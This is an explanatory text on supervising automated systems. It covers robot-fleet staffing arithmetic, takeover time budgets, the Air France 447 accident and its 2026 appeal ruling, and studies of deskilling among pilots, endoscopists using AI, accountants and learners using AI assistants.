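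Some evidence suggests that people adapt. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of reading every request, could be a good strategy, but it depends on problems being visible. Even when the dangerous commands were in plain view, in Anthropic's test, testers who had already reviewed more requests caught fewer of them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also found that practice alone did not cure complacency. Experience probably teaches people to supervise more efficiently but not to catch rare failures, because they hardly ever get to practise on them.

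### How many machines one person can supervise

All of these remedies need time, and the number of machines determines how much of it the worker has. Suppose that each robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs help, and that each call for help takes her 1 minute. In every 10 minutes, each robot takes up 1 minute of her time, so the most she could serve is

(9 + 1) / 1 = 10 robots.

If a worker supervises ten robots and each needs her attention a tenth of the time, she would never have a free moment, and if two needed her at once, one would have to wait. If her employer decides that she may be busy at most 70 percent of the time, she can supervise at most seven.

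The calculation so far assumes that she understands each robot's situation the instant it calls. If she needs 30 seconds to find out where the robot is and what it was doing, each call takes a minute and a half. The ceiling becomes (9 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 7 robots, and 70 percent of that is 4.9, so she can supervise four robots instead of seven. This is a good argument for a screen that shows a robot's situation as soon as it calls.

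In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise, which has since closed, said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars were receiving help 2 to 4 percent of the time. By this formula, one assistant could serve at most 25 cars at 4 percent, or 17 if the assistant is busy no more than 70 percent of the time. At 2 percent, the limits would be 50 and 35. Cruise's staffing was therefore towards the cautious end of what the formula allows.

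If one worker supervised sixty robots and each call took a minute and a half, each robot would have to run for a little over two hours between calls to keep her within the same 70 percent limit. She would still get a call about every two minutes. If she also had to look at 490 alarms a shift for 20 seconds each, the alarms would take up about a third of her time, and each robot would have to run for more than four hours between calls.

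The formula counts only the robots that call for help and leaves out the time she needs to find the ones that are going wrong without calling, which is the harder part of the job. Looking at each of sixty robots for five seconds every ten minutes would take half her time. An employer who sizes the fleet by the number of calls alone assumes that nobody will look for silent failures.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst hour can be. If a collapsed shelf stops ten robots at once, and each takes the supervisor a minute and a half to deal with, the last one waits more than 13 minutes. That is tolerable if the robot is stopped in an empty aisle, but not if it is blocking a fire exit.

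## Taking over or stopping the machine in time

In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the person, either at a planned moment or suddenly. A sudden takeover must happen within a time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when it is too late to act. For example, a supervisor has to take over quickly when a robot is driving towards fallen boxes, but not when it has stopped in an empty aisle.

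### Adding up the seconds

Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second towards a blocked area 30 metres away when a picker presses the button that reports the boxes. The robot will reach them in 30 / 1.5 = 20 seconds. Before then, the alert has to reach the desk, and the worker has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and press the right control. The robot then has to receive the command and stop. The times below are invented, but an employer could measure real ones:

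| Step | Seconds | Distance left at 1.5 m/s | Distance left at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the desk | 2 | 27 m | 28 m |
| The worker notices it | 5 | 19.5 m | 23 m |
| She understands what is wrong | 8 | 7.5 m | 15 m |
| She decides and acts | 3 | 3 m | 12 m |
| The robot responds | 4 | 3 m too far | 8 m |

The steps take 2 + 5 + 8 + 3 + 4 = 22 seconds, two more than she has. In the table, the robot keeps its full speed until the end. If it instead slowed evenly over the last four seconds, it would stop exactly at the edge of the blocked area, but a worker who was one second slower would still be too late.

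*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calls the time left over after a takeover the takeover buffer. Here the buffer is minus 2 seconds, because the robot reaches the boxes 2 seconds before the worker has taken over. At 1 metre a second, the robot would have taken 30 seconds to reach the boxes, leaving a buffer of 8 seconds. Driving at that speed everywhere would make every trip take 50% longer, so the employer might require it only where the software's information may be unreliable, such as in an aisle that no robot has scanned for ten minutes.

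The worker can also save time by stopping the robot before she understands the problem. Without the 8 seconds for understanding, the steps take 14 seconds, and the robot stops with 9 metres to spare even at the higher speed. She can then look at the camera without time pressure. This works only if it is safe for the robot to stand still and nobody blames her for stopping it when the aisle turns out to be clear.

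Sometimes no practical speed leaves the worker enough time to intervene. If a picker steps out from behind the racking 3 metres ahead, the robot reaches him in 2 seconds at its normal speed and in 3 seconds at the lower one. It would have to travel at 14 centimetres a second to give the worker the 22 seconds she needs, so it has to stop automatically instead.

### How quickly people take over

Most research on takeover times comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from an alert, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

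Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the alert* | −0.54 s |
| An alert rather than none | −0.58 s |
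| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration rather than only by sight* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Age made no consistent difference. For the warehouse desk, the results support using an audible alert, keeping the worker's hands free of anything she would have to put down first, and giving her some practice. They also suggest that she will respond more slowly in her first real emergency than in drills.

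Average takeover times are hard to use because drivers take longer when they have more time available. In the study with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds. An earlier review found an average of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had 7 seconds. People apparently use the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position. A short takeover time may therefore show only that the driver had to hurry, so employers should not treat it as the time a person needs.

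Accidents also depend on the slowest responses, not the average. If one takeover in a hundred is too slow and the desk handles ten urgent takeovers a shift, about one will fail every ten shifts. Earlier reviews had suggested that a fully distracted driver needs more than 7 seconds, or that 10 seconds is enough. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded.

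Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and likewise found no takeover time that applies to all situations. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from four car manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so this average is a poor guide to how fast a worker who is also answering the packing stations will respond. A driver is also already in the vehicle that needs help, facing the hazard, whereas the warehouse worker first has to find the right robot among sixty. The employer should time the whole sequence at the desk during a busy hour and plan for the slow responses.

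### Hands on the controls

Researchers could measure how long a driver takes to regain control up to the moment the driver's hands and feet are back in position, or up to the first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues use the first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify by the wheel turning more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moving more than 10 percent. They cite two studies in which the time to get into position barely changed across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Working out what is happening takes longer in some situations than in others. A driver who runs out of time may act before working this out, which Liang and colleagues call "rush control".

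Even the deliberate input is poor evidence of awareness, because a startled driver can turn the wheel more than 2 degrees. Zhang and colleagues mention studies in which drivers who were busy or short of time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The warehouse worker could likewise have her hand on the joystick within a second but not know which way the robot is facing, and drive it into the boxes if she guesses wrong.

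### The loss of Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic, and a pilot took manual control almost immediately. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, which recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

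The flight had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with a captain and two copilots. At about 2:02 in the morning, the captain left the cockpit to rest, as the airline's procedures allowed. He had implicitly made the less experienced copilot his relief. That copilot, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience. The other had 6,547 hours and held a management post at the airline's operations centre.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected as the aircraft cruised at 35,000 feet in light to moderate turbulence. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the computers had detected that the readings no longer agreed. The computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The screen listed the disconnection and the mode change, but no message identified the airspeed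 readings as the cause.

The copilot called "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected the roll with large movements while pulling the nose up sharply. Within seconds, a stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading the messages on the screen aloud. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which would have given them a pitch and engine thrust to hold.

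The colleague noticed they were climbing and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Meanwhile, the speed shown on the left-hand side became correct again after 29 seconds. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, which made it harder to hear anything else.

After those 46 seconds, the stall warning started again and continued for 54 seconds, but neither pilot ever mentioned it. The pilot had to push the nose down to recover, but he applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

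The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. He had not seen what led to this, and the stall warning stopped at about the time he came in. It stopped because the computers rejected the data it depended on whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot at the controls later pushed the nose down, which was the right response to the stall, the data became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he seems to have responded to the warning by wrongly pulling up, which silenced it again.

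The pilots made a deliberate input almost at once, which counts as an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving experiments. But they lacked a clear picture of the situation, and their first inputs made it harder to form one. BEA notes that they needed to make a more decisive correction with each passing second.

### What the investigation established

The recorders show what the pilot did and when, and that the aircraft responded to his inputs, but not why he kept pulling up. BEA offers several possible reasons, including surprise, preoccupation with the roll, and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast, which would fit with his reducing thrust twice. Guiding bars had reappeared on his display and may have encouraged him to raise the nose, but the recorders did not store what his side of the instrument panel displayed.

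BEA does not treat the crew as unusually poor pilots. Neither copilot had received high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Crews who lost their airspeed readings on earlier flights had also failed to apply the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Those flights ended safely, which helps explain why the airline, Airbus and the authorities had not recognised that the procedure was failing.

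BEA's criticism is that nobody had clearly settled who was in charge, and that the two copilots did not tell each other what they were trying to do. At one point the more senior copilot took over the controls and the junior one took them back, neither announcing it. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) mentions experts, including some from the official investigation, who suggest that copilots often hesitate to contradict their superiors in an emergency. This does not fit the decisive first minute, when the captain was out of the cockpit and the senior copilot was telling the junior one to descend.

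The accident shows that three qualified pilots can fail to recognise a problem that has a known remedy, even with minutes to do so. It is a single case, which investigators examined because it ended badly, so it cannot show how often sudden takeovers fail.

### Designs that give the worker more time

A machine can warn in stages instead of handing over control all at once. In the warehouse, the system could mark aisle 6 in amber on the map when the last scan is old, sound an alert when a robot comes within 45 metres of a reported obstacle, and brake the robot if nobody has responded by the time it is 10 metres away. At 1.5 metres a second, an alert at 45 metres gives the worker 30 seconds. An alert at 30 metres would give her the same time if the robot slowed to 1 metre a second.

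However, drivers could mistake a very early request for a false alarm, according to research cited by Liang and colleagues. They therefore prefer a small but positive buffer. The amber marking should not require the worker to act, so that the sound keeps its meaning.

Staged alerts help only if the machine can detect that something is wrong. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, argues that supervisors cannot know when to step in if automation is silent. He wants machines to indicate their current state, the next change of state, and any reason that change might not happen. His example is Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983. The pilots had probably not noticed that the autopilot had never switched from holding a heading to following the planned route. The warehouse equivalent would be an alert when a robot should have turned out of aisle 6 but has not.

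A safe holding state, such as a robot standing still, removes most of the time pressure on the person taking over. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can hold a suitable pitch and thrust for a while, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires. On flight 447, it was up to two surprised pilots to do this. If a machine can hold a safe state by itself, letting it do so is usually the best choice.

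Control can also return to the worker gradually. The robot might keep braking for obstacles and stay at walking pace while she takes over the steering, and release the speed limit only after she confirms on the camera which way it is facing. At that speed, she could correct a wrong first movement before it did harm. The drawback is that she and the software share control for a time, so the screen must show whether she or the software is steering. It also helps if she chooses when to take over. The US Army's aviators understood the situation better when they decided on handoffs themselves.

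A remote stop is the simplest control to use, but it needs a working radio link. An employer can prepare for a lost link by having each robot stop automatically when it no longer receives a regular signal from the desk. The worker also needs separate controls for stopping one robot and the whole fleet. If the only button stops all sixty robots, she will hesitate to press it when she is worried about only one aisle. Legal requirements for remote supervision may determine some of these choices.

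### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped robot can block a fire exit or hold a fire door open. Hard braking can throw boxes off a tall pallet. If a robot has trapped a picker's foot against the racking, stopping it prevents worse injury but leaves the foot trapped, so somebody must be able to back the robot away or lift it.

The employer can mark places where robots must not stop and have them continue slowly to the nearest clear bay. The obstacle brakes should still stop a robot to avoid hitting someone. If a robot does stop in a marked place, the worker needs a second action she can take quickly, such as sending a colleague with a release key, because a stop button alone would not let her remove the danger.

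### Permission to stop

A worker does not have real control over the fleet if she is formally allowed to stop it but loses her bonus or has to defend herself to a manager each time she does. She has the responsibility without the power, a problem Gaube and colleagues warn about.

The pressure not to stop is strong because most justified stops look needless afterwards. At twenty trips a minute, the warehouse loses 40 trips in a two-minute stop. If a collision would do as much harm as losing 2,000 trips, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is above 40 / 2,000, or 2 percent. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 stops would prevent nothing. A manager who counts those 49 as mistakes will teach the worker to wait until she is certain, which uses up the seconds she needs to act. If a person could be injured, stopping is worthwhile at a much lower probability.

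An employer can put a worker's authority to stop the machine in writing, let her stop it first and explain later, and count the lost trips against the operation instead of her targets. Managers should still look for patterns in the stops. If the same aisle causes ten needless stops a week, it probably needs another camera.

### The moral crumple zone

When a takeover fails, people easily blame whoever was at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Flight 447 is one of her cases.

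The legal dispute over the flight partly fits her account. Air France and Airbus denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*. In 2023, a court acquitted both. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

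On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal, convicted both companies of manslaughter, and held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. According to Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026), the court found that Airbus had underestimated known problems with the probes and had not adequately informed airlines, and that Air France had not adequately trained its crews for this failure. Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions.

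The blame shifted from the pilots only after almost seventeen years. The case is also less clear-cut than Elish's term suggests, because the aircraft did what the pilots told it to. They had enough control to prevent the crash but did not understand enough to use it. BEA, whose task is not to assign blame, lists both the pilots' inputs and the failures of training, display and feedback that help explain them. An employer who wants to prevent the next accident needs to consider both.

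An employer can make it less likely that a supervising worker becomes the crumple zone. Before the job starts, it can use the time budget to find failures in the table that she could notice but not stop in time, and make someone else responsible for those too. The system should record what her screen showed and which alarms were sounding, as well as what she pressed. BEA had to reconstruct part of what the flying pilot saw, and recommended cameras that record the whole instrument panel. The employer can also review takeovers that ended well. If three workers in a month took 25 seconds to take over when the budget was 20, and nobody was hurt only because the aisle was empty, the employer can change the robots' speed before someone is.

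## How reliance on automation weakens professional skill

A worker who has time to act and permission to stop the fleet still has to know what to do. The crew of flight 447 had full control of their aircraft, but neither copilot had trained to fly it by hand at high altitude.

A supervisor can lack a skill because she has lost it, never acquired it, or learned it wrongly. The loss is called deskilling, and it happens when a machine takes over the work that kept the skill in practice. For example, a former forklift driver who once knew every blind corner in the warehouse may forget them after two years at the control desk. A recruit who has only seen the warehouse on a map never knew them. Another worker may have learned that a stopped dot on the map is a robot waiting its turn. Because this is nearly always true, she has lost the habit of checking the camera.

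A forklift driver who has forgotten a skill needs a reminder, a recruit who never learned it needs a full course, and a worker with a bad habit needs to see cases in which the habit fails. But most studies measure only unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the machine's help, so a poor result does not show why the skill is missing.

### How a skill fades

Automation takes away practice, and some skills survive this better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained,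 picturing where the aircraft was, and recognising abnormal situations. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite later research that also found unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

Automation also removes feedback. When the warehouse worker chose the routes herself, she could see that a bad choice had caused a traffic jam, and choose differently the next day. Now that the software chooses, she cannot learn anything about her own judgement from a jam. If she overrules the software, she never finds out how its route would have turned out.

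People also put in less mental effort when automation is doing the work. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked airline pilots in a simulator what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots spent 20 percent of the time on thoughts unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 percent when they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Lower effort can harm performance immediately, even if the skill is intact. Over the years, it may also deprive people of the mental practice they could get from following what the machine is doing.

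### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, could fly without automation. They removed different parts of the automation and counted serious errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

The pilots still handled the aircraft well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but serious errors during the arrival were not significantly more common that way than on autopilot. The pilots did worst with only the flight director on. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while following it, and only 2 of 32 without it.

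None of the pilots still practised navigating by radio beacon without the navigation computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio correctly, but seven misjudged when to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Most of the errors came from failing to look at the chart, work out the aircraft's position, and decide what had to happen next.

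Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the alerts that would have identified the fault. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading too far | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Compass heading is off | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
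| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the instruments. All five who did not check the altimeter against other instruments strayed from their altitude. The airspeed failure resembled the one on flight 447, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen of the 16 then lowered the nose, as the pilot of flight 447 needed to do, but half of them set off the warning at least four times before resolving the problem.

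Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so they could not measure a loss of skill directly. They inferred it from the pilots' accounts of thorough early training and from the finding that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). This correlation fits the idea that pilots who stop following the automation lose skill, but it would also appear if some pilots were generally less attentive than others.

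A larger study looked at recent practice. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a second analysis of the same flights, give the pilots' average experience:

| Group | Pilots | Total flight hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
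|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Short-haul pilots stayed closer to the ideal path than long-haul pilots, although long-haul pilots of the same rank had flown more hours. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or the time since flight school.

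The two groups flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340, which could account for part of the gap. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Both aircraft are highly automated, and long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are longer. The study is therefore good evidence that skill depends on recent practice, but weaker evidence of how much practice automation takes away.

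Casner and colleagues found that pilots had kept their handling skills, but they counted only large errors. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every small deviation from the path and found that long-haul pilots had lost some precision. The results are compatible because a pilot can lose some precision and still be safe by Casner's measure.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

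Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

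The mix of patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower. But the patients may have differed in other ways, and the records lacked a reason for the examination in 37 percent of cases.

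The doctors were also busier. The total number of examinations, with and without the tool, rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of about the same length. Hurried doctors would probably find less, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

Doctors could also see whether the tool was on, and may have made less effort when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such a tool become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient if the cause was reduced effort, but a doctor who is trying less hard has not necessarily lost any skill and might recover at once.

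Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues think it unlikely that the doctors' skills changed over the period for some unrelated reason, because experienced doctors' skills would hardly change so fast. The same reasoning makes a rapid loss caused by the tool less likely, and lower effort or a change in patients more plausible.

The detection rate was also lower than expected in examinations that used the tool. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which such tools raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the rate with the tool should have been around 36 percent. It was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved without any tool a few months earlier, although this difference was not statistically significant. Either a change in patients or a real loss of skill that the tool only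 partly made up for would explain why rates in the later period were low both with and without the tool.

The result also depends heavily on the five female doctors, who account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate among the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average in the next measurement, and Budzyń and colleagues say this may have happened at the two centres with the best starting rates.

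Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without the tool. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas are also usually larger, so a doctor who was looking less carefully might still find them.

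A Japanese study had the opposite result. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years after it installed an AI tool in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In examinations without the tool, doctors with a high initial detection rate improved, and those with a low one stayed about the same. The study is longer and larger than the Polish one, but it covers a single centre and includes no beginners. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the tool. The study also compared examinations with and without the tool, rather than doctors who used it with doctors who never did, so general improvement over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

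Critics also disagree about what a fall would mean. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on the tool to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Neither study measured whether doctors got better at anything else.

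In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors learn to look for the tool's marks rather than for growths. They cite an experiment in which doctors using such a tool moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal tissue for a growth. A trainee who learned to search this way would learn the skill wrongly. The experiment shows how doctors search while the tool is on, but it is not yet known whether the habit persists without it.

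In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues fairly describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever such a tool is in use, but employers should not treat six percentage points in three months as the rate at which people lose skill.

### The accountants who lost their software

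A company may not find out its staff have lost a skill until it removes the automation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had done the firm's fixed-asset accounting, which includes working out how much value equipment loses each year. In 2015 the firm replaced this software with a general accounting system that did not automate the work. The accountants had to do the calculations themselves, usually in a spreadsheet, and found they no longer fully knew how.

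*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, explains the loss as a cycle. The accountants relied on the software, and because it worked, they and their managers grew complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, to keeping up their own knowledge, and to whether the results were right. As their skill faded, they had to rely on the software more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

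Nobody had a reason to interrupt this cycle because the accounts were still finished on time. The loss of skill became visible only when the software was gone. Even then, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager thought highly of the automation and believed complacency had left his team unprepared.

The researchers conducted 18 interviews with 16 people, starting more than a year after the change, and had no record of how skilled the accountants were before it. In the first round of interviews, only two of the employees who mentioned the old software worked directly on fixed assets. The task was also difficult enough that a company could support itself by selling software for it, so some of the trouble might have arisen even if no one had lost any skill. The case convincingly shows how a loss of skill can stay hidden, but not how often this happens.

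Workers' confidence is a poor guide to their actual skill. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence.

Gan and Gan argue that an organisation can let its workers' skills decline even if nobody is complacent. In their mathematical model, people and an automatic checker both look for errors. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors a skilled person catches while it is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In one example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 percent, and the organisation stops routine practice. When the checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5 percent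 of errors, compared with the 75 percent they would have caught with the poorer checker.

These figures come from assumptions, not from observed workers. But the model shows why an employer should not treat good results with the machine as proof that people could manage without it. It also suggests that urging workers to stay alert would not be enough, because everyone in the model foresees the loss and accepts it as the cheaper option.

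### Learning a skill with an assistant

The Polish doctors and the accountants had learned their work before the software arrived, but newcomers may have to learn theirs while using it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2026 Anthropic study in which Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and randomly assigned half of them an AI assistant. Everyone could search the web and read instructions. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

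The engineers were assigned to groups at random, so this study is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. It tested a skill the engineers had not yet acquired, so it does not show that they lost any skill. It also covered only one short task, and the engineers with the assistant might have caught up with more practice. Their weakness in diagnosing errors is still worrying for supervision, because people need that skill to check an agent's code.

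Gan and Gan report that the results also depended on how the engineers used the assistant. The engineers chose how to use it, so those who learned more may have been more curious or capable to begin with. A school experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which kind of help each pupil received.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that would give them the answers, some with a tutor program designed to make them work through the problem, and some without AI. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 percent higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127 percent higher. In the exam that followed, which all students took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the students who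 had practised without AI. The tutor group did about as well as those students, so its large gains during practice did not carry over to the exam.

Some workers do seem to learn from an automated assistant. Tsipursky also reports a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced a program that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the program was temporarily unavailable, its users kept some of the improvement. They seem to have picked up ways of communicating that the better agents already used.

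The evidence from these outages is only suggestive, and it comes from one firm. Tsipursky's explanation is that a support agent decides what to do with each suggestion, sees how the customer reacts, and soon faces a similar case. Students who copy an answer get none of this practice. Neither study tested this explanation, but it agrees with what is known about practice and feedback. The explanation is not encouraging for the warehouse worker, because the fleet software carries out routes itself instead of suggesting them for her to try, and she sees the result only if she is watching.

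For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used a detection tool during colonoscopies. Early-career doctors, who had the most left to learn, relied on the tool most and often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors generally searched for themselves first and consulted it selectively, while most late-career doctors stopped using it. The interviews did not measure skill, so the alerts may have been teaching the early-career doctors what to look for.

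The evidence on older technologies is more reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But pupils using a calculator still decide which calculation to make, whereas generative AI can make that decision for them. Margondai and colleagues consider this a plausible reason why AI might do more harm, but say it still lacks good evidence.

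Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence they reviewed up to September 2026 isolates the link that matters most to an employer, which is whether changing how much people practice affects how well they later detect errors without help. The most defensible reading is that assistance weakens learning when it replaces a person's own thinking, and can support learning when the person still has to decide and sees the result.

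### Which lost skills matter

People have always let skills go when a machine made them unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who no longer know how to change gear by hand, but they see a problem when workers remain responsible for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in if the automation fails. Accountants, for instance, can be legally liable for the tax reports their software produces.

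An employer can use the failure table to tell the difference. If noticing, judging or dealing with a failure in the table requires a skill, its loss matters. For the warehouse worker, the result might be:

| Skill | When she needs it | Does losing it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning efficient routes for sixty robots | Never, because the robots stand still if the software goes down | No |
| Driving a robot by remote control | When a robot is stuck | Somewhat, but she can drive slowly |
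| Noticing that the map and the camera disagree | While the software is running and no alarm has sounded | Yes |
| Predicting where traffic will go | Before she closes an aisle | Yes, because people may be in the next one |
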